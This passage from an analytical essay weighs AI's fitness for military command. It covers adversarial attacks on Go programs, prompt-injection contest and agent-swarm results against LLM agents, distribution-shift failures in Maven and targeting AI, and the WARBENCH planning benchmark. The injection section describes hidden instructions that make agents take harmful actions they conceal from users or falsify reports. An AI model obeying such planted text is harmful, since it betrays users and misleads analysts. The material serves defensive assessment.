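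KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker then lost all 50 games in one test against a newer KataGo. But after more training, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same trick. The developers' response also shows how much influence a data poisoner might hope to gain from a few examples, since changing less than a thousandth of the training games changed how KataGo handled one kind of position.

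Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's ongoing training on known attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. The third was a Go program they built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to check whether KataGo's design caused the vulnerability. Newly trained attackers beat all three.

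| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 4% |
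| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But another attacker, left over from the ninth round, still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack; the difficulty is an opponent who adapts. The variants of the ring trick look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to stop, but the program had to learn them more or less one at a time.

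Greater skill does not necessarily make a system harder to mislead. In Go, systems were both skilled and easily misled, even though conditions favored the defender because the game is adversarial by nature and each side has only a limited set of legal moves. A skeptic can reasonably worry that a machine strategist would win every exercise and then lose to an enemy who had studied it.

The analogy has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attackers also practiced at length against an exact copy of a program that never changed, while an enemy may never obtain a copy of a classified system. The ring attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not practiced against. Those rates are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but they are too low to rely on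 in war.

### How well current agents resist hidden instructions

Secrecy protects military LLMs less, because many of them are closely related to products that anyone can use, and an enemy can practice on the public versions first. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody writes that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, has reached more than 1.7 million users and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August. He worries mainly about careless users, but he also notes that every new connection gives an enemy another place to probe.

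One large public contest suggests that such practice would carry over. In the contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers tried the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, 44 to 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model.

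The 0.5 percent is an average over attempts. At least one attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, and that figure matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this.

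Newer models resist these attacks better. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has turned the most transferable attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic reported in September that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. The success rate within 15 attempts was 6.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 5. It was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others.

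But these attacks came from contests against other models, so nobody had tailored them to Fable 5.1. They resemble the fixed attacks that Go programs learned to handle with little effort. In November, a Google DeepMind team tested attacks that adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes on which wordings came closest to working. They had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. They succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 94 scenarios, whereas attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark had succeeded against it 9.2 percent of the time. The tests aren't equivalent, because DeepMind's allowed more tries and asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor, which look less suspicious. Even so, the gap is very large for the same model.

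The table shows the share of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted attack, first by attackers running on the same model and then by attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

| Defending model | Same model attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% | 6% |
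| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 87% | 66% |

Resistance to the strongest attacker rose rapidly over four models, from 1 percent to 66 percent. Resistance to an attacker of the same generation has changed little since 3.7 Flash, because the attackers improved too. 3.7 Flash's resistance fell from 82 percent to 31 percent when a newer model attacked it. An army that keeps a model in service for five years should pay most attention to this drop.

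Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted attack in 1 percent of scenarios. Armed forces like such models because they can run them on their own hardware, without relying on a vendor, but they would also have to supply nearly all of the protection themselves.

More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance. In another benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3 percent of attempted runs against GPT-5 and 8.4 percent against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. How a developer trains a model seems to affect its resistance more than how capable the model is.

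Attacks can also do damage without taking control of the agent. In *INFUSE*, attacks took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 only 8.4 percent of the time, but its score for doing the user's task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 when the material contained an attack. Degrading the agent's work might be enough for an enemy, just as radio jamming is useful without control of the radio.

For intelligence work, the most worrying attack is one that changes the facts in a report. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in documents that models turn into compliance paperwork. Attempts to make GPT-4o, by now an old model, falsify content succeeded every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, with attacks succeeding 10.7 percent of the time on average. But four kinds of attack, including attempts to override its instructions or extract data, succeeded only 0 to 5 percent of the time, so the remaining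 kinds, which include falsification, must have succeeded much more often.

### Deceived staffs and layered defenses

Human staffs also fall for deception. Before D-Day, the Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to persuade experienced German officers that the main landing would come at Calais. A fair test would therefore compare a staff that uses AI with one that doesn't, both facing the same deception. No one has published such a comparison for the attacks described here. In Go, however, Tseng and colleagues judged that none of the defended programs was as robust as a human.

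Copying makes the comparison harder, because every copy of a model has the same weakness, while a lie that fools one intelligence officer may not fool the officer in the next division. In Anthropic's email example, the same email in a thousand inboxes would compromise every agent that summarized it. Copying also helps the defender, who can repair every copy at once after discovering an attack. On balance, it probably favors whoever moves first, because an enemy who has saved an exploit for the opening day of a war can use it before anyone can write the repair.

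Engineers usually respond by adding safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's products scan incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and some also use a separate program to block dangerous actions. If each layer missed 10 percent of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1 percent would get past both. Measured gains can be much smaller. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and in 57.1 percent with them. The safeguards helped, but much of the difference between the two settings came from what the agent was doing.

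Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's outer defenses for their main tests but left them on in a smaller one. In the smaller test, a different attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The model resisted far better than in the main test, where its resistance was 1 percent, but the attacker was also weaker and had fewer tries, so the defenses can't be credited with all of the improvement.

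A more promising approach is to restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted material. An agent that reads captured documents but has no way to send messages can't leak anything, even if the enemy has fooled it. It can still write a false summary, so an analyst needs to check its work against a second source that the enemy doesn't control.

Developers can also automate the search for weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play and then used to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to hidden instructions. The method resembles the nine rounds of attack and defense in Go, on a far larger scale, so the useful test is whether GPT-5.6 resists attackers that were not used in its training. GPT-Red was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

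The Pentagon has funded similar work for years. DARPA, its research agency, started the GARD program in 2019 to develop defenses against deception, along with shared tools for testing them. A later program, SABER, set out to build a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems. Browne and Bailey also mention the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure as a place to gather the evidence they want before deployment.

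### Where vulnerability matters, and what it implies about ability

How far a commander can trust one of these systems depends heavily on who supplies its inputs. A program that predicts when a helicopter gearbox will fail reads sensors inside the military's own aircraft, so an enemy would have to tamper with the aircraft or the training data to mislead it. A program that sorts intercepted messages reads text that the enemy wrote. The same model could be fit for the first job but not the second. Most of the dull work that Horowitz and Kahn recommend resembles the first job, but cybersecurity doesn't, since an intrusion log contains whatever text the intruder chose to leave in it. So the evidence for conclusion 3a, that current systems shouldn't have such roles, is strongest where an enemy can write the input and the system can act on it unchecked.

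It gives much less support to the claim that far more capable systems are a long way off. The ring trick appeared in 2022, about six years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the trick was not evidence that superhuman Go was still far away. Similarly, an agent that sometimes follows a hidden instruction might still do most of the cognitive work required by definitions of AGI.

A strategic agent is different, because resisting a thinking opponent is part of its job. For such agents, the Go experiments give the skeptics some support. KataGo's developers began training against the ring trick in December 2022, and a version from May 2024 still lost to it more often than not. If other systems behave similarly, a machine that plans campaigns brilliantly could arrive well before one that a commander could safely use against an enemy who has studied it.

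## Distribution shift: performance in conditions unlike those of training

AI systems also fail in war when nobody is trying to fool them. Snow, dust on a lens, or a move from open desert into a city can expose a system to data unlike the data it was trained on. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. It doesn't always hurt performance, but a system whose performance drops sharply because of it is brittle, and war produces many unfamiliar conditions.

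### What can change between training and war

Suppose a program classifies an image of a vehicle, x, with a label, y, that is either "launcher" or "not a launcher". Its training data contain a certain mixture of images and correct labels, written P(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between the mixture in training and in use, and sorts shifts by which part of the mixture has changed.

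The inputs, P(x), may change while the right answer to each input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a program that learned from pictures of launchers on sand may miss a launcher under snow. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) points out that viewing angle, time of day and biome can all vary between missions, and the differences aren't always as obvious as those between tundra and jungle. Faulty equipment also changes the inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

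The base rates, P(y), may change even though launchers and trucks look the same. For example, an army might train its detector on a test range full of launchers and then use it on a highway where nearly every vehicle is a truck.

The relation between input and answer, P(y | x), may also change. Early in a war, a white pickup on a back road probably belongs to a farmer. Once the enemy has lost its armored vehicles and starts moving troops in pickups, the same image needs a different answer. The Iranian school that an American missile struck in February is a similar case, though the outdated information was in a database rather than a trained model. The school's site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times, and the military reportedly took the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Moreno-Torres and colleagues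 call a change in P(y | x) the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. Software can detect snow in a picture, but after this kind of shift the pictures may look the same as before, and only new information about what they show would reveal the change.

An opponent can cause any of these changes on purpose. Camouflage changes the inputs, and hiding launchers among civilian trucks changes the base rate. Inflatable decoys change the relation, because an image that used to indicate a launcher may now indicate a decoy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat an adversary as a cause of shift rather than a separate type. The cause matters in practice, though, because an adversary, unlike snow, can choose the conditions that a detector handles worst and change them again once engineers have retrained it. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, says in the Air Force Times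 article that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on his front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

### A good detector and a rare target

A change in base rates can make a detector useless even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a launcher detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity raises an alarm for 95 of every 100 launchers and stays silent for 95 of every 100 other vehicles. If half of the 10,000 vehicles on a test range are launchers, the detector raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are right.

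On the highway, one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. Among 10,000 vehicles there are now 100 launchers, which set off 95 alarms, and 9,900 other vehicles, which set off 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16 percent. In general,

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the share of vehicles that are launchers. The detector classifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly in both places, so a test report that gave only its accuracy would not warn anyone.

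For 95 percent of alarms on the highway to be right, the detector would have to raise false alarms for about 0.05 percent of ordinary vehicles instead of 5 percent. An easier remedy is to have a second detector of the same quality check every alarm. If the two made unrelated mistakes, about 78 percent of the confirmed alarms would be right, though the pair would miss about 10 percent of launchers instead of 5 percent. But snow that causes errors with one camera will probably cause errors with another, so the real gain would be smaller.

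A human lookout with the same error rates would raise the same proportion of false alarms, so this weakness is not specific to AI. This shift is also the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the new base rate can put it into the formula and demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. But the commander often doesn't know the base rate, because the number of launchers on the road is what he or she is trying to find out.

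### Confidently wrong

How much changed inputs harm a program's performance depends on the features it relies on. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a tumor-classification program tested at two new sites. The images at both sites differed greatly from its training images, but its performance fell substantially at only one. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can therefore detect the change, but it can't show whether the program still works.

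The Air Force had a much worse result with an experimental target-recognition program, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The program had learned to spot a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident in its answers. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

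The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", which seems to favor the skeptics' case, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. A person who had only seen missiles from the side might also have struggled at first. The program's confidence is the more serious problem. If it had reported 25 percent confidence, an operator would have known to ignore its answer.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explains in the same article that brittleness arises when the training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Companies that build driverless cars can fix this by filming more streets, but nobody can film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle in every season. Military developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from real ones. The artificial images help only to the extent that the developers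 correctly guess what the missiles will look like in a war.

### Maven's record

The longest public record of this problem in the field comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that special operators in Somalia found its first algorithms useless and disconnected them. The algorithms later became somewhat useful, and in one raid they spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of their detections were still wrong.

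When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American soldiers passing information to the Ukrainians ran into the same problem. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The soldiers gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. By May, according to Kraus, the soldiers were often sending the Ukrainians possible targets with Maven's help, and on their busiest day they sent 267.

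The overnight retraining is good evidence that developers can repair this kind of brittleness quickly. But they needed pictures of the new conditions, which they got only after the war had begun. It also helped that the Russian tanks were lined up on a road and that nobody was attacking the Americans, which gave them time to retrain. If an army relied on such a system for its own defense, the system would perform worst on the first day of a war.

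The most specific accuracy figures are from 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg, repeated them in the present tense after the Iranian school strike, but they describe the software of 2024 or earlier and don't measure Maven's current accuracy. Air Force Times also gives no figure for analysts in bad weather. People see less in fog too, so the figures don't show whether the gap between analysts and Maven widened in those conditions.

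Statements since then have been vaguer. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave Maven a "C" in August 2024, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. The corps had measured it every 90 days against a 2020 baseline, and he said it improved every time. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* quotes an official in 2025 reporting more than 20,000 active users and faster targeting. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the intelligence agency that runs Maven's image recognition, claims "high accuracy" but gives no number. The government seems to have published no accuracy figure since 2024, so neither the skeptics nor Maven's supporters have good evidence about the current version.

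*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also learned to switch algorithms off when their accuracy dropped. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the drop, which is harder when the program still reports high confidence and the analyst has no time to check its answers.

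A less accurate machine can still be useful if it processes far more material. The Modern War Institute (2026) writes that algorithms can exceed people in scale, but not necessarily in accuracy. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) reports an official's account that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and that adding LLMs raised it to five thousand. Unless the error rate has fallen substantially, the number of mistakes has risen too.

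Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve them and to teach soldiers when to trust them. Distribution shift partly supports his argument, because no exercise produces quite the same data as a war. But it also means that people in the war zone suffer from the early mistakes. Manson calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool", although she documents how far Maven has spread.

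Her reporting also shows why a failed project is not always evidence of brittle AI. She tells Bateman that target recognition aboard drones has not been successful, though algorithms trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. She attributes much of the failure to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of installing software on many kinds of drone.

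### WARBENCH

In *WARBENCH* (March 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether LLMs that draft battle plans, a broader task than Maven's image recognition, also do worse as conditions change. They built 136 scenarios, each a single engagement from a conflict since 1945 with real names removed. They discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorized, though the more rigorous of their two checks worked only on open-weight models.

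In each scenario, the model acts as a commander and drafts a plan. One is based on the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels hold a building that overlooks the government's supply route, a crowded maternity hospital stands behind it, and a dust storm is blowing. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed a fake radio message warning the rebels that attack helicopters were on the way. The model had itself said that the storm grounded helicopters, and Li and colleagues object that the rebels would know they couldn't attack in it. The model also promised to protect the hospital but ordered snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, some of which were parked beside the hospital.

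Plans earned up to 10 points: 3 for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues divided the total by 10 to get a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the nine models' scores in open country and in cities, and their scores when the two sides were closely matched and when one was more than three times as strong as the other.

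| Model | Open or desert | City | Forces up to 2:1 | Forces over 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
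| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues call this "extreme structural brittleness", which seems too strong for the best models. It also isn't clear that distribution shift caused the drop. The models did best in wars between states too, and Li and colleagues suggest that training text covers such wars more fully, which would point to distribution shift. But cities are also harder to fight in, because they are full of civilians and block the view, so an experienced officer would presumably score lower there too. Giving officers the same scenarios would help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, but the paper reports no scores for people. The exact size of the drop is uncertain as well, because only 18 scenarios took place in open country and 28 in cities.

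The stronger models lost less performance between open country and cities. The three closed models dropped by 0.14 to 0.17, the three large open ones by 0.20 or 0.21, and the three small ones, which started much lower, by 0.22 or 0.23. If that pattern holds, better models should also be less brittle. Resistance to prompt injection, however, depended only weakly on general ability.

The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, which matters to a unit whose communications the enemy may jam, but they were close to useless. They took about half a minute to answer, against the five-second limit Li and colleagues set, and compressing them to save time and memory made them worse. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cut Phi-3 Mini's overall score from 0.22 to 0.12 and Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with the laws of war from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. Even Claude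 Opus 4.6, which had the best compliance rate at 92 percent, violated those laws in about one of every twelve opportunities.

Li and colleagues removed a share of the sentences in each scenario to imitate the fog of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20 percent missing, 0.74 with 40 percent and 0.52 with 60 percent. The paper describes the last drop as a catastrophic failure, but any planner does worse without most of the evidence. If the judges kept the same checklist, a model would lose points for not naming a target that its briefing no longer mentioned. The models' behavior is more damaging than their scores, because they seldom grew cautious or asked for more information and often resorted to comparing troop numbers.

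In another test, conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced some of the facts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 when 40 percent of the facts were replaced, compared with 0.74 when 40 percent were missing. A planner who spotted the conflicts and set the doubtful reports aside would be roughly as well off as one who had never received them. Much of the 0.26 gap therefore probably comes from the model trusting reports it should have doubted, although some of the false ones may have been impossible to spot. Li and colleagues found that models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. This is the benchmark's best evidence for the skeptics, because conflicting reports are normal in war and an enemy will supply more of them.

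The scoring is a weakness. The three LLM judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also under test. Li and colleagues averaged the judges' scores, so a third of each judge's result came from its own scoring of itself. Favoritism doesn't obviously explain the ranking, since DeepSeek finished behind Gemini, which wasn't a judge. But the researchers compared the judges with human experts on only 27 scenarios, and only on whether a plan broke the law. They report no such check on tactical quality, which soldiers would be better qualified to assess than the military lawyers who wrote the checklists. The same judges scored every terrain, so comparisons between terrains are probably more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

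Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The paper's conclusion that models are not ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised was reasonable for the models tested, especially the small ones. The scores don't show how far those models were from being ready, because nobody knows what score a competent captain would get.

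### What success in mathematics shows

Those who think skeptics exaggerate brittleness can point to mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved statements that specialists had failed to settle for decades. Nobody had written those proofs, so the systems could not have copied them from their training data. This refutes the strong version of the brittleness claim, that a model can only rearrange solutions it has already seen. Horowitz and Kahn may have meant something narrower by "brittle generalization", and the useful question now is which kinds of new problems the models still fail on.

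Skeptics can answer that war plans can't be checked the way mathematical proofs can. A computer program can go through a formal proof line by line and reject it if any step fails, so an AI system can make hundreds of attempts and keep only one that passes. If 1 percent of independent attempts work, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a valid proof, and nobody needs to look at the failures. A commander can't keep refighting a battle until a plan works. Simulating the plan first helps, but this only tests it against the simulation's assumptions, which may describe the very conditions the war has changed.

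Checkable answers also make training easier, because a model can practice on a vast number of problems and get immediate feedback. And mathematics involves few of the shifts that occur in war. A new conjecture is a new input, but the rules for a valid proof stay the same and no opponent can change them. The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can handle new inputs, but much weaker evidence that it would detect when a familiar input has come to mean something else.

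But software can check parts of a military plan too, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel or the helicopters can fly in the forecast weather. A check of that kind would have caught the flaw in DeepSeek's radio trick. People can also check some output. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force leader named Cropsey argues for narrow uses of AI in which operators have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like.

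Neither a model nor a human planner can check, before the fighting starts, whether the enemy will behave as the plan assumes. Generals also learn from past wars and exercises, and some have prepared thoroughly for a different kind of war from the one they had to fight. The skeptics' case therefore depends on whether models are slower than people to detect that past lessons no longer apply. WARBENCH's test with conflicting reports comes closest to measuring this, but it had no human participants.

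## Whether language models can exercise strategic judgment

Models given contradictory reports in WARBENCH tended to accept one version and ignore the conflict. A good intelligence officer would ask what could have produced both reports, and might suspect a double agent or a unit that had moved overnight. Some skeptics think engineering can never give machines this ability. Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most general version of this argument in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They say that command decisions require abduction, while machine learning performs induction, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction.

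### Induction and abduction

Induction generalizes from past cases. If an enemy battery has shelled a village at four every morning for ten days, a soldier expects shells at four on the eleventh.

Abduction infers the best explanation from little evidence. Suppose an enemy battery fires on ten mornings and is silent on the eleventh. It may have run out of shells, pulled back, or stopped firing to lure the defenders into the open. The earlier mornings are little help in deciding which, because the guns fired on all of them. A patrol then reports that it heard engines heading west during the night. The commander decides that the battery has probably withdrawn and sends a company forward on that guess. The Duke of Wellington said that the business of war was "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) quotes the line as a description of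 deduction, but this kind of guessing is abduction.

If Hunter and Bowen are right, conclusion 3b holds for any machine-learning system, and better test scores would not weaken it. Their claim is therefore much stronger than Horowitz and Kahn's observation that certain failings have lasted since 2022.

Part of abduction does reduce to induction, however. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation h, given evidence e, is proportional to

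P(h) × P(e | h)

or how common the explanation is, times how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Say that batteries on this front run out of shells on 5 percent of nights, withdraw on 3 percent and set ambushes on 2 percent. Say also that a patrol would hear engines heading west on 10 percent of the nights when a battery runs out, 80 percent of the nights when it withdraws and 30 percent of the nights when it sets an ambush. The products are 0.5, 2.4 and 0.6 percent, so withdrawal has a probability of 2.4/3.5, or about 69 percent. All six of the starting numbers could come from records of past nights.

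Someone has to list the possible explanations before the formula can be applied. In 1944 an American unit played recordings of armored vehicles through loudspeakers to mislead the Germans. A commander who never thinks of loudspeakers gives that explanation no probability. Hunter and Bowen's argument is therefore strongest as a claim that machines can't come up with explanations they haven't been given.

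### From how a model learns to what it can do

The argument also depends on the assumption that a system trained by induction can perform only induction. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts text better, but that process alone doesn't show what the trained network computes. The text includes detective stories, accident investigations and histories of military campaigns, and a network that can work out why the guns stopped firing will predict the next line of such a history better than one that can't. Natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people capable of abduction. Finding out whether training has done the same for a language model requires testing the model.

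There is some evidence that how a model learns doesn't determine how it reasons. Many people who hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, wrongly answer that the ball costs ten cents. According to the Modern War Institute's *AI's Not to Reason Why Because We Don't Know If It Can*, such errors appeared in language models as they grew, then faded once the models were large enough. They also faded in smaller models that researchers prompted to reason in steps. Since all of these models had learned from text, the results count against the general assumption, but they don't settle the case of the silent guns, which involves abduction rather than arithmetic.

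Hunter and Bowen were writing about what they called "narrow AI". The journal received *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* on November 3, 2022, about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and accepted it the following July. The argument holds up well against narrow systems. A program that sorts pictures into "launcher" and "not a launcher" will never generate the hypothesis that the enemy is using loudspeakers, but an LLM trained on accounts of 1944 might. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the LLM would only be repeating its training data, but an officer who thought of loudspeakers because he knew military history would be doing much the same. Even if they limited their claim to explanations with no precedent, the mathematical proofs of 2026 would make it hard to insist that models produce nothing new.

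Models in simulated crises try to explain their opponents' behavior. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three LLMs play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One of them wrote that its opponent's mismatched signals suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and decided to assume deception. Choosing between two explanations on little evidence is abduction, at least in form. The models also got explanations wrong. After Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at judging its own actions, but Payne thinks Claude was doing it on purpose. A wrong explanation is still an attempt at abduction, though, and human staffs produce plenty of them. The remaining question is how good the models' explanations are, which is easier to answer by experiment than on principle.

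### Donovan at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf extend the argument about abduction to generative AI, citing an exercise as evidence. On July 1, 2025, officers training to be Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack with help from Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did any of the students' papers or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the tool could not supply the missing idea because it could only return patterns from the data it had been given.

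The example doesn't fit that conclusion very well. The connection between China and Taiwan must be one of the most common patterns in writing about a conflict between China and the United States, so a system that was good only at induction should have found it. The students, who can presumably reason abductively, missed it too. The exercise does show that Donovan failed to catch a blind spot its users already had. That's a serious fault in an adviser, but it could come from the way they prompted it or from a mediocre model.

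In a game on July 18, a team playing U.S. Army Pacific asked Donovan for solutions at an early stage. Donovan, which was running GPT-4o on a classified network, recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. About thirty minutes in, the players realized that they couldn't carry it out, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game. They rightly call their evidence anecdotal, since it consists of one remark and one bad plan. Still, as with the misidentified Chinese ship, people deferred to a plausible document that a few minutes of checking would have discredited.

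*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025), a commentary published by the Army War College in December, gives the clearest account of what Donovan couldn't do. The college's war gamers had used the system in a weeklong, secret-level game in late May and found that it had no built-in ability to calculate. If a planner asked how long a brigade would need to reach a port, Donovan produced a plausible figure without calculating it. It was also weak at geospatial reasoning (distances, routes and the positions of things on a map), which made its movement tables even less reliable. And it couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless someone managed its memory, so it learned little from its users.

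A wrong movement time is plainly an error, and it can leave a brigade without fuel on the wrong side of a river. But these were failures of a particular product, built on a model that OpenAI had released a year earlier. A language model that can run code can calculate a march time in the ordinary way, and route-planning software has existed for decades. Donovan's failings stayed unfixed because the Pentagon experiment that paid for the licenses didn't allow the government to pay Scale AI for improvements. The Donovan case thus supports conclusion 3a for that tool in 2025, but for forecasting it is better evidence about procurement than about AI.

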